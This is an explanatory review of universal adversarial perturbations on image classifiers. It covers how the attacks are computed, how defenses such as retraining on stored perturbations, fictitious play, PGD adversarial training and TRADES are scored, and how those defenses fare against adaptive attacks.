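# Defenses against universal adversarial perturbations, and how they fare against adaptive attacks

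## What is a universal perturbation, and how is a defense against it scored?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a small, fixed pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier mislabel most of the images it is added to. An attacker computes the pattern once, in advance, and can then add it to any image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first described the effect in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) and measured it on six neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their patterns were barely visible but changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 test images, depending on the network.

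Researchers have since proposed many defenses: retraining the classifier, cleaning its input, altering its inner layers, screening out perturbed images, and proving limits on the damage. How good a defense looks depends heavily on whether the tester took it into account when computing the perturbation, and on which score they reported.

### Classifiers, gradients and budgets

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixel values of an image x and returns a label. In a neural network, f contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes a probability for every category and returns the most probable one. Training compares these probabilities with the right answer using a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The cross-entropy is near zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without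 limit as the probability falls towards zero.

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss by computing the gradient with respect to the weights and moving the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead, following the gradient with respect to the pixels to raise the loss.

An attacker who could change an image without limit could paint over it, so researchers cap the size of the perturbation at a budget, ε. Most papers apply the budget to the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value on the scale from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 10, every pixel value may rise or fall by up to 10 at the same time. Some papers also use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ε to 10 for the ℓ∞ norm and 2,000 for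 the ℓ2 norm. An average ImageNet image has an ℓ∞ norm of about 250 and an ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, so each budget is about 4% of the image's norm.

### The definition

A perturbation v is universal for a classifier f if it meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε

P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ, for an image x drawn at random

Here δ is the share of images on which the perturbation is allowed to fail. The definition doesn't set its value, but defense papers often test only perturbations that change at least 80% of labels.

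An image-specific perturbation answers to a looser requirement, because the attacker has the image in hand and needs a pattern that works on that image only. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from random noise within the budget, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any pixel change that has gone over the limit. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, express the difference in two formulas, where L is the loss, y the correct label and E the average over images:

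Image-specific: E( max over v(x) of L(x + v(x), y) )

Universal: max over v of E( L(x + v, y) )

The image-specific formula takes the maximum inside the average, so each image gets its own worst pattern, while the universal formula takes it outside, so all images share one pattern. The universal value therefore cannot exceed the image-specific value, which is one reason to hope that training against image-specific perturbations also helps against universal ones.

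Universal perturbations are weaker than image-specific ones but more convenient for the attacker, who only has to add the same pattern to every image instead of obtaining each image beforehand and computing a new perturbation for it. Mummadi and colleagues give the possibility of a physical attack as a reason to take the threat seriously. A semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens adds roughly the same pattern to every picture the camera takes.

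A network also has many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five for the same network by shuffling the order of the images used to compute them. The five were nearly perpendicular to one another (their normalized inner products stayed below 0.1). Blocking one pattern does not block the rest, and when the same researchers retrained a network on a stored set of patterns, it remained largely vulnerable.

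### How an attacker finds one

The original algorithm went through the images one at a time. If the current pattern did not yet change an image's label, the algorithm looked for the smallest extra change that would, added it, and shrank the result back to the budget. This is slow, since every image needs a search of its own. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, replaced it with a direct maximization of the average loss over N images:

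maximize over v: (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ + v, yᵢ), subject to ‖v‖ ≤ ε

The attacker starts with v at zero, draws a small random batch of images, say 128, and adds v to each. The attacker then computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to v, moves every pixel of v one small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips each pixel of v to between −ε and ε. The next batch starts from the updated v. This is called stochastic projected gradient ascent, where "stochastic" refers to the random batches and "projected" to the clipping.

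Given the same 5,000 images and ten passes over them, the gradient method cut the accuracy of the ImageNet network Inception-V1 from 69.7% to 19.8% in 482 seconds, while the older algorithm took 9,856 seconds and cut it only to 40.7%. Batch-wise ascent on the average loss has since become the common approach, according to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). That paper's refinement of the approach changes between 92.9% and 98.4% of labels on five undefended ImageNet networks.

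When the attack is used as a test, the result depends on how the gradient ascent takes its steps. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a network with 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Its accuracy fell to 42.6% with steps along the plain gradient and to 13.8% with steps along the gradient's sign. A tester who used only the plain gradient would have reported about three times the accuracy measured under the stronger attack.

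Another ingredient is a cap on the loss, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and a few images with enormous losses can dominate the average. For example, a network might label each of ten images correctly with probability 0.9. Pattern A lowers the probability of the correct label to one in a million on two images and leaves the other eight unchanged. Pattern B lowers it to 0.1 on all ten, with a wrong label taking the remaining 0.9. Pattern B is the better universal perturbation, since it fools ten images and A fools two. But the average loss is 2.85 for A and 2.30 for B, so ascent on the uncapped loss favors A.

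Shafahi and colleagues therefore capped each image's loss. Mummadi and colleagues did the same at about the same time, setting the cap at −log 0.2, or about 1.61, so that an attacker gains nothing by pushing the correct label's probability below 0.2. Under that cap, pattern A averages 0.41 and pattern B averages 1.61, so the ascent favors pattern B. In an experiment on the ImageNet network Inception-V3, a cap of 9 gave a stronger perturbation than no cap.

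### Static, transfer and adaptive attacks

A static attack computes a perturbation on the undefended classifier and applies it to the defended one. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, used this attack to test the first dedicated defense, a perturbation rectifying network (PRN) that sits in front of the classifier and tries to undo the perturbation. The test assumes that the PRN stays secret. They acknowledged in a footnote that stronger attacks are possible if it does not, because gradients can flow through the PRN and the classifier together, but they expected their separate detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily.

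A transfer attack uses a perturbation computed on a different network from the target. Attackers use this method when they cannot inspect the target, because networks often share weaknesses. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a perturbation computed on the network VGG-19 changed 77.8% of that network's labels and between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on five others. One computed on GoogLeNet changed only 39.2% to 46.2% of the labels on other networks. Transfer attacks are thus usually weaker than direct ones, so stopping them is an easier test for a defense.

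An adaptive attacker knows the defense and runs the ascent on the whole defended system. For a retrained classifier, this only means using the new weights, but if the defense puts a cleaning stage in front of the classifier, the gradient has to pass through that stage too. In the threat model of Mummadi and colleagues, the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a supply of similar images, but must choose the pattern without knowing which images it will be applied to.

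A defense can score well against static perturbations and still fail when the attacker adapts to it. Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, tested the Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Against static perturbations, the PRN's restoration accuracy (explained below) was 0.936, which appears close to a full recovery. When the attacker could use gradients through the PRN, the perturbation changed 87% of labels, about as many as on CaffeNet with no defense.

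The term "white-box" is ambiguous when a model has a defense. Surveys such as *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) use it for attacks by someone with access to the target model, but that could mean the network alone or the network with its defense. In their main comparison, Borkar and colleagues use it for perturbations computed on the network that the defense protects, without the defense, which are static attacks in the sense used here. They call adaptive attacks "secondary" attacks.

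### Three scores that can disagree

The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most widely adopted measure, and papers on new attacks still report it. Shafahi and colleagues avoided it because it also rises when a perturbation turns a wrong label into the correct one. The ratio also counts changes from one wrong label to another.

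These cases are not rare. CaffeNet classifies only 56.4% of clean images correctly, so if a perturbation changes 80% of its labels, at least 23.6% of all images were already misclassified before their labels changed. The fooling ratio can also make a useless defense look perfect, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would have a fooling ratio of zero.

Accuracy under attack, the share of perturbed images that the classifier still labels correctly, avoids both problems. It needs to be reported with clean accuracy, since 50% under attack is a drop of 6 points for a classifier that starts at 56% and 29 points for one that starts at 79%.

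Attacks that aim for one particular wrong label are also scored by targeted success rate, the share of images from other categories that the network gives the attacker's label. A defense can look far better by this measure than by accuracy under attack. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) reports both for its method of fine-tuning a network. On VGG-19, the targeted success rate fell from 70.1% to 7.7%, while accuracy under attack rose from 6.7% to 43.1%. The attack now rarely produces the attacker's label, but the network's accuracy is still about a third lower under attack than on clean images.

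Restoration accuracy needs the most care. Akhtar and colleagues introduced it to reflect a system that does not know whether an incoming image is perturbed. They test the defended system on a set that is half clean and half perturbed, and divide its accuracy by the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images:

restoration accuracy = (c′ + a′) / (2c)

where c′ and a′ are the defended system's accuracies on clean and on perturbed images, and c is the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean ones.

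Now apply the formula to a classifier with no defense. In the tests by Borkar and colleagues, CaffeNet scores 56.4% on clean images and 10.9% under attack. Its restoration accuracy is (0.564 + 0.109) / (2 × 0.564), or about 0.60, before anyone has defended anything. Half of the test images are clean, so even a perturbation that ruined every image it touched would leave a score of 0.5. The same paper gives the figures for four other networks:

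| Network, no defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Restoration accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 56.4% | 10.9% | 0.596 |
| VGG-F | 58.4% | 15.0% | 0.628 |
| GoogLeNet | 68.6% | 26.0% | 0.691 |
| VGG-16 | 68.4% | 24.0% | 0.681 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 27.0% | 0.670 |

A score above 0.9 therefore has to be compared with a floor of 0.6 to 0.7, not with zero. A simple correction is to calculate how much of the distance from the floor to 1 a defense has covered. The PRN's 0.936 on CaffeNet covers 84% of that distance, which is still good for a static test. On VGG-16 it scored 0.690, but the floor there is 0.681, so it restored almost nothing. JPEG compression of the input scored 0.554 on CaffeNet, which is below the floor and so worse than leaving the images alone.

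The formula also obscures trade-offs between clean and perturbed accuracy because it adds them together. A defense that lowers accuracy by five points on clean images and raises it by five under attack gets the same score as one that changes neither.

The choice of test images also affects the score. Akhtar and colleagues ran each experiment twice, once on all their test images and once on only those that the undefended classifier labels correctly when clean. For the PRN on VGG-F, the score was 90.3% on the full set and 83.2% on the selected one, with the same perturbations. The classifier starts at 100% accuracy on the selected set, so any change of label is an error, and no wrong labels can change to correct ones to offset it. This gap tends to be wider for less accurate classifiers.

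### Why the budget matters

On ImageNet, work on universal perturbations has mostly kept the original budget of 10 out of 255. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used it for a large comparison of attacks, and the 2025 attack described above used it too. Work on image-specific perturbations uses much smaller budgets, because a perturbation made for one image can be smaller than one that has to work on all of them. Shafahi and colleagues note that a budget of 2 is often enough for image-specific attacks to do considerable damage to an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

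The current standard budget for testing image-specific robustness on ImageNet is 4. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models at that value, and the four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained at it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the leaderboard's 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under image-specific attack at 4. Those figures cannot be used as estimates of accuracy under a universal perturbation of size 10. Using one pattern for every image weakens the attack, but allowing each pixel to change two and a half times as much strengthens it, and only a direct test can show which effect is larger. This mismatch in budgets is mostly absent on CIFAR-10, where 8 is common for both kinds of perturbation.

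Mummadi and colleagues search for the smallest universal perturbation that makes a network misclassify 75% of images, rather than setting a perturbation budget in advance. For their undefended networks, the smallest size they found was 14.9 on CIFAR-10 and 8.4 on a 200-category subset of ImageNet, and a successful defense raises this size. The result is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because a better search might find a smaller perturbation that causes the same misclassification rate.

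## Why was retraining on a stored set of universal perturbations not enough?

The most direct defense is to add universal perturbations to the training images, keep the correct labels, and retrain the network on the result. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this in their 2016 paper. They then attacked the network adaptively, computing a new perturbation on the retrained weights, and it still changed the predicted label for most images.

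### Fine-tuning on ten patterns

The experiment used VGG-F, an ImageNet network on which the original attack changed 93.7% of labels. The researchers computed ten universal perturbations for the network, then fine-tuned it by training it for five more epochs (passes over the training images). Each image had a 50% chance of having one of the ten perturbations, picked at random, added to it. They scaled the perturbation to the smallest multiple that changed that image's label, because using a fixed strength had led to more overfitting.

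A new universal perturbation with a budget of 10 then changed 76.2% of the fine-tuned network's labels, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. Errors on clean images increased slightly. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, computed for the fine-tuned network, and five more epochs. The share of labels changed rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below the 76.2% reached after the first.

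### Why new patterns keep working

The usual explanation is that the network overfits to the stored perturbations. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues expect a network trained this way to resist only the fixed perturbations it has seen. Mummadi and colleagues also give overfitting as the probable cause. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) contrasts training on a stored set with ordinary adversarial training, in which the perturbations change along with the network.

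Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, provide the most direct evidence. They trained a generator, a neural network that turns 100 random numbers into a universal perturbation, to attack a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10. They then retrained the classifier on images carrying the generator's perturbations, trained another generator against the retrained classifier, and repeated this process for 20 rounds. After each retraining, the classifier correctly labeled nearly all images carrying the perturbations it had just trained on, but the next generator produced new ones that fooled it. Attack success fell by only 25% between the first round and the last, and eventually neither the generators nor the classifier improved.

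Measurements on the undefended CaffeNet help explain why there are so many patterns to find. For each of a large set of images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that altered the label. Such a change points directly to the nearest part of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label switches. Most of these directions lay in a small subspace. If they had been unrelated from one image to the next, a universal perturbation would have had to be about as large as random noise to work. A random mixture of the subspace's 100 main directions, with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. A random pattern of the same size from the full space, which has roughly 150,000 dimensions, changed only 10%. An attacker can search the whole subspace for a strong pattern, but ten stored patterns can span at most ten of its 100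 dimensions.

Fine-tuning also moves the decision boundary, which changes which perturbations fool the network. Within each round of both experiments, the perturbations stayed fixed while training changed the weights they had been computed against. As described, each round also trained only on the latest perturbations, so nothing kept the network from losing its resistance to earlier ones. Neither team reported whether it lost that resistance.

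### Fictitious play: answering the whole history

*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to keep training on the earlier perturbations. It treats defense as a game between an attacker, who picks a universal perturbation to raise the loss, and a classifier, which the defender trains to lower it.

In such games, responding only to the opponent's latest move can be a mistake. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each choose whatever beats the other's last move, they can cycle through the moves forever. In fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951, each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the share of each move then approaches one third, which is the best mixed strategy.

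To apply this to classifiers, let L(f, v) be the average loss of classifier f on the training images when all of them carry perturbation v. The game starts with an ordinary classifier f₀ and with v₀ = 0, which stands for the clean images. In round n, the two sides move as follows:

Attacker: vₙ = the v within the budget that maximizes (1/n) · [ L(f₀, v) + … + L(fₙ₋₁, v) ]

Classifier: fₙ = the f that minimizes (1/n) · [ L(f, v₀) + … + L(f, vₙ₋₁) ]

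So the attacker looks for one pattern that does well on average against every classifier so far, and the defender trains a classifier that does well on average against every pattern so far. At the end, the defender uses a classifier drawn at random from f₀ to fₙ.

Storing the attacker's history is cheap, since each perturbation takes up only as much space as one image. Storing the classifiers is expensive, because every round adds a complete network that has to be ready for use. Pérolat and colleagues therefore replaced the collection with a single network, trained on the average of the objectives that the past classifiers had minimized. In practice a round has three steps:

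1. Train the single network for 5,000 or 10,000 steps on the clean images and all the stored perturbations.
2. Compute one new universal perturbation against that network by gradient ascent.
3. Add the new perturbation to the store.

The averaging has a side effect that is easy to miss. Every past classifier trained on the early perturbations, but only the recent ones trained on the late perturbations, so the average favors the early ones. In round 3, when the store holds two perturbations, the objectives to be averaged are:

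- f₀ and f₁: L(f, v₀) each
- f₂: ½ · [ L(f, v₀) + L(f, v₁) ]
- f₃: ⅓ · [ L(f, v₀) + L(f, v₁) + L(f, v₂) ]

The average gives the clean images 71% of the weight, the first perturbation 21% and the second 8%. By round 45, the clean images would have about 12%, the first perturbation about 7% and the newest about 0.05%. Under the formula as written, the network trains least on the perturbations computed against its most recent weights.

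Pérolat and colleagues tested the network after each round with the newest perturbation, before adding it to the training set, so this test was also adaptive. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 16, twice the common value. Ordinary training gave the best accuracy on clean images, with fictitious play slightly behind. Only the network trained by fictitious play was robust to attack. Standard adversarial training, which uses image-specific perturbations, gave no protection in this experiment. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, they used a budget of 8, and accuracy under attack almost matched accuracy on clean images.

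For ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 with a budget of 24, more than twice the usual 10, and concluded that the method can make classifiers robust on large datasets too. They presented the results as training curves without percentages, so the size of the gain is hard to compare with other work. They also used the same attack procedure for training and testing, so another kind of attack might have done better.

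### The comparison with adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues later compared both methods with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet20 that classified 93.25% of clean images correctly before any defense. They measured each defended network's clean accuracy and the size of the smallest universal perturbation they found that caused a 75% error rate. A defense can usually raise one of these by lowering the other, so they trained the adversarial versions at many settings and compared the best combinations each method could reach.

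The stored-set method computed ten perturbations from 10,000 training images, fine-tuned the model for five epochs, and repeated this five times. Fictitious play trained the model for 45 epochs, adding one new perturbation at the start of each and drawing at random from all those collected so far. Both methods did worse than every version of adversarial training in the comparison. At the same accuracy on clean images, a smaller perturbation was enough to defeat them.

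The fictitious-play result calls for some caution because Mummadi and colleagues did not reproduce the original setup exactly. They drew the stored perturbations with equal probability, whereas the formula above makes early ones more likely to be drawn. They also computed the perturbations with the older image-by-image algorithm instead of gradient ascent. However, they reported a trade-off similar to the one in the original paper's plots.

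The ranking also depended somewhat on the attack. The comparison above used gradient ascent. In a second test, the researchers attacked the same networks with the image-by-image algorithm at a fixed perturbation size of 20. Fictitious play had used this kind of perturbation in training. Standard adversarial training still clearly beat training on the stored set. For fictitious play, the researchers claimed only that it did worse than their own shared adversarial training, which computes each perturbation for a small group of images.

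The difference in computing time was large:

| Method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|
| Standard or shared adversarial training | 189 |
| Fine-tuning on a stored set | 3,118 |
| Fictitious play | 3,840 |

The two older methods took about 16 and 20 times as long. Much of that time probably went into the slow image-by-image algorithm. Pérolat and colleagues used gradient ascent instead, so the 3,840 seconds may overstate how long their published method takes. But even they considered it infeasible to compute a new universal perturbation for every training batch, because this takes several orders of magnitude longer than computing an image-specific one. Their network therefore trained for thousands of steps against a store that did not change, the condition that Mummadi and colleagues blame for the overfitting.

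### A retest in 2025

Sun and colleagues used retraining on a stored set as a baseline for their own defense. The attacks they tested aimed for one specific wrong label. Sun and colleagues assumed that the defender knew this label, computed ten perturbations aimed at it, and fine-tuned the network on a small set of clean images (at most 5% of the training set). As in the original experiment, each image had a 50% chance of having one of the ten perturbations added to it.

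Before any defense, accuracy under attack averaged 12.6% over the paper's seven networks, and the targeted success rate averaged 79.4%. After fine-tuning on stored perturbations, the averages over six networks were 47.6% and 22.3%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. When Sun and colleagues instead fine-tuned on image-specific perturbations aimed at the same label, accuracy under attack was about the same, at 46.4%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 10.4 points.

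This result can't be compared directly with the apparently weaker one from 2016, because the two tests measured different things. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a new perturbation on the fine-tuned network. Sun and colleagues reported such attacks only against their own defense, so the 47.6% was most likely measured with perturbations computed on the undefended networks. An adaptive attacker would probably push it lower.

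The defender also knew the target label, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge is an unrealistic advantage. Without it, a defender who wanted ten universal perturbations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would have to compute 10,000. Computing one with the original algorithm took Sun and colleagues more than 40 minutes.

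## Does standard adversarial training also protect against universal perturbations?

Standard adversarial training is the usual defense against image-specific perturbations. It avoids the main weakness of retraining on a stored set, because it computes new perturbations for every batch of training images. But the network never trains on a universal perturbation, so any protection against one is a side effect. This protection was strong in two early experiments and absent in a third, and a 2025 retest gave mixed results.

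### How the training works

The defender looks for weights w that keep the loss low even on the worst version of each image within the budget:

minimize over w: (1/N) Σ [ max over vᵢ of L(xᵢ + vᵢ, yᵢ) ], subject to ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender approximates it with PGD, repeating this update a few times for each image in the batch:

v ← clip( v + α · sign(gradient of L(x + v, y)) )

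Here α is the step size. Suppose α is 4 and the budget is 8. If the change to one pixel starts at +3 and the gradient is positive for two steps, the change becomes +7 and then +11, which the clipping cuts back to +8. After the last step, the defender updates the weights once on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then moves on to the next batch.

Each PGD step needs a gradient computation, so with the seven steps Shafahi and colleagues used, one weight update takes eight gradient computations instead of the usual one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it replaces the PGD steps with a single step of size ε.

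Many defenders also keep some clean images in the training, so that accuracy on them doesn't fall too far. They minimize a weighted sum:

σ · (loss on perturbed images) + (1 − σ) · (loss on clean images)

Pérolat and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. Mummadi and colleagues tried several values between 0.3 and 1.

### Why it should help

The theoretical reason is an inequality between average losses, or risks. The expected risk is the average loss on clean images, and the universal and image-specific risks are the average losses under the two kinds of worst-case attack defined earlier. Mummadi and colleagues showed that, for the same network and the same budget:

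expected risk ≤ universal risk ≤ image-specific risk

The universal risk is at least the expected risk because a universal attacker could choose the pattern that changes nothing. The image-specific risk is at least the universal risk because an image-specific attacker could add the best universal pattern to every image.

The argument works for any loss, including one that counts 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, so it also gives a lower bound on accuracy. If a network classifies 50% of images correctly under the worst image-specific attack with a budget of 8, it classifies at least 50% correctly under every universal perturbation with the same budget.

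An example with two images shows how the risks can differ. Suppose the attacker can add +1 or −1 to an image, or leave it unchanged. The network misclassifies image A only under +1 and image B only under −1.

| Perturbation | Image A | Image B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | correct | correct | 0% |
| +1 on both | wrong | correct | 50% |
| −1 on both | correct | wrong | 50% |
| +1 on A, −1 on B | wrong | wrong | 100% |

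Only an image-specific attacker can use the last row. If ten images were each vulnerable to a different pattern, an image-specific attacker would still fool all ten, while a universal attacker would fool only one.

Adversarial training can protect much better against universal perturbations than against image-specific ones. Mummadi and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8 to train a network that labels every pixel of a street photograph, then tried to make it output the labels of a different street scene. An image-specific perturbation of size 11 was enough, but the smallest universal perturbation they found had a size of 62.5. They suggest that an image-specific perturbation can both add features of the target scene and erase features of the original, such as the edges of windowsills. A universal perturbation can only add features, because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will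 be.

### What the inequality does not guarantee

The inequality compares attacks with the same budget, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than those used in training. A network that resists every image-specific perturbation of size 4 might still fail against a universal perturbation of size 10. This mismatch in budgets matters most on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues noted that no ImageNet network at the time could resist image-specific perturbations of size 10, so they compared their own defense with PGD training only on CIFAR-10.

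The inequality also works in only one direction. A model that fails against image-specific perturbations of size 10 may still resist universal ones of that size, since its universal risk may be far below its image-specific risk. So PGD training's inability to produce image-specific robustness at a large budget is not, by itself, evidence that it fails against universal perturbations.

Finally, the inequality concerns the true worst case, while training uses only the perturbations that PGD finds. If the training attack is weak, the network can have a low training loss but a high image-specific risk, and its universal risk may then be high too. Mixing in clean images loosens the connection further, because the defender then minimizes a blend of the image-specific risk, which is an upper bound on the universal risk, and the expected risk, which is a lower bound.

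### Two positive results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and attacked each one adaptively with universal perturbations of the same size.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Single-step (FGSM) | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| PGD, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |

The universal attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, PGD training reduced accuracy on clean images by eight points compared with ordinary training.

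Single-step training did much worse under attack, which fits the warning about weak training attacks. A network can learn to resist a single large step without becoming robust, because the training may flatten the loss near the clean images. The gradient there is tiny and doesn't reliably point to where the loss is high. An attacker who takes many small steps can get past the flat region, and universal attacks typically take hundreds.

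Mummadi and colleagues tested many more training settings. They scored each network by its threshold, the size of the smallest universal perturbation they found that caused a 75% error rate. They started from an ordinary ResNet20 and fine-tuned it for 65 epochs, using four PGD steps per batch. These are their results with equal weight on clean and perturbed images:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Threshold |
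|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| 2 | 91.8% | 30.6 |
| 4 | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| 6 | 87.6% | 39.4 |
| 8 | 85.4% | 42.3 |
| 10 | 82.6% | 47.3 |
| 14 | 71.8% | 61.3 |
| 18 | 66.6% | 55.8 |
| 22 | 64.5% | 93.3 |
| 26 | 62.2% | 63.8 |

Training with a budget of only 2 doubled the threshold and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The protection therefore extended far beyond the training budget, although the inequality does not guarantee this. The researchers called standard adversarial training "surprisingly effective" against universal perturbations.

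Giving the perturbed images more weight also helped. At a training budget of 8, raising this weight, σ, from 0.3 to 0.9 increased the threshold from 40.6 to 50.6 and lowered clean accuracy by only one point.

A network at its threshold already misclassifies three out of four images, so we can't infer from a threshold of 42 how accurate the network is under a perturbation of size 8 or 16. The search can also miss small perturbations that work. The threshold jumps to 93.3 at a training budget of 22 and then falls to 63.8 at 26, which looks more like an unreliable search than a real difference in robustness.

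The attack may also have been weaker than the one Shafahi and colleagues used. Their ordinary network fell to 9.2% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8, while the ordinary ResNet20 reached a 75% error rate only at a perturbation size of 14.9. This is only weak evidence because the networks differ, but it is safer to use the thresholds to compare networks within the same experiment than to treat them as absolute values.

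### The experiment that found no protection

In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Pérolat and colleagues, PGD training gave no robustness to universal perturbations of size 16. The PGD-trained network was also the least accurate of their three networks on clean images. The researchers were surprised by the lack of robustness and suggested that the large perturbation size explained it.

The later thresholds count against that explanation. Mummadi and colleagues trained 36 networks on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, and the lowest threshold was 28.1, so at size 16 their attack could not raise the error rate of any of these networks to 75%, though it could for the undefended network. Whether Pérolat and colleagues trained with a budget of 16 or the more common 8 matters little, because the 36 networks cover budgets above and below both values. Even if the true thresholds were half the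 measured ones, every network trained with a budget of 8 or more would still have a threshold above 16.

Short training does not explain the result either. In Pérolat and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedule, the last learning-rate cut comes after 450,000 steps of 256 images each, or about 2,300 passes over the 50,000 training images, compared with 65 passes in the fine-tuning experiment. If the PGD-trained network followed this schedule, it trained far longer than the networks that turned out robust.

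Three differences remain:

- **The network.** Pérolat and colleagues used a plain convolutional network modeled on VGG, whereas both positive results come from residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers.
- **The starting point.** The ResNet20 had already learned to classify clean images before its adversarial training began.
- **The attack.** Pérolat and colleagues list 20,000 steps for computing a universal perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues used 200, and Shafahi and colleagues show perturbations computed with 400.

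Attack length deserves the most attention, because a search that runs 100 times as long could find perturbations that a shorter one misses. None of the three teams varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is still unclear. The failure looks like an exception, since two teams got good protection with different residual networks and different training code. But it is a reason to rerun those two teams' tests with a much longer attack.

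### Brief fine-tuning and TRADES

Sun and colleagues used PGD training as a baseline for their own defense. They fine-tuned networks on untargeted image-specific perturbations, which aim for any error rather than a particular wrong label, and then tested them against targeted universal perturbations of size 10. On average over six networks, accuracy under attack was 29.5%. The attack still produced its target label on 45.5% of images, and clean accuracy fell by 16.8 points. Fine-tuning on stored universal perturbations raised accuracy under attack to 47.6%, but the defender knew the target label.

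This protection is much weaker than in the two positive experiments. Yet the test was probably easier, because the perturbations were most likely static, as with the stored-set baseline.

The amount of training may plausibly explain this. The defender had at most 5% of the training set, which is about 60 images per category for ImageNet, the dataset used for three of the six networks. Mummadi and colleagues had about 1,300 images per category in their ImageNet experiment and fine-tuned for 30 epochs. Sun and colleagues gave the PGD baseline the same settings as their own method, which takes 7 to 36 minutes per network. A network trained so briefly can easily lose clean accuracy before it becomes robust. The comparison is fair for a defender with little data and time, but it doesn't show what full adversarial training can do.

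They also tested TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES trains the network to classify clean images correctly and penalizes it if its predicted probabilities change when PGD perturbs the image. The weight of the penalty sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With TRADES, accuracy under attack was 81.6%, and the attack produced its target label on only 2.2% of images, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points.

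These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same six networks. Even the six most accurate of the paper's seven networks average only 84.8% on clean images before defense. A loss of 11 points would leave clean accuracy at 73.8% at most, yet the reported accuracy under attack is almost eight points higher. Perturbed images are very unlikely to be that much easier to classify than clean ones. The TRADES result may come from a different selection of networks or test images, so the 52-point gap between TRADES and PGD fine-tuning can't safely be attributed to the training method alone.

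### ImageNet and current robust models

Mummadi and colleagues also ran the closest test of whether training with a budget of 4 protects against universal perturbations of size 10 on ImageNet. They fine-tuned a wide residual network on 200 ImageNet categories. The undefended network had 77.6% clean accuracy and a threshold of 8.4. Training only on perturbed images, with a budget of 4, raised the threshold to 23.9 and lowered clean accuracy to 71.8%. With an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, the threshold was 18.9 and clean accuracy was 74.5%.

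Both thresholds are well above 10. Training with a budget of 4 therefore protected against universal perturbations two and a half times as large, at least in that the attack could no longer cause errors on as many as three quarters of the images. The error rate at size 10 is unknown, and a task with all 1,000 categories would be harder.

Larger training budgets added little. When training on perturbed images, increasing the budget from 4 to 10 raised the threshold from 23.9 to 27.9, but clean accuracy fell by another eight points, to 63.5%. With the equal mix, the same increase lowered the threshold from 18.9 to 13.9.

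Under a universal perturbation, the undefended network gave almost every image the same wrong label, although the attack didn't target any particular label. After adversarial training, the wrong labels were spread over many categories, and the perturbations that still worked were large enough to be clearly visible.

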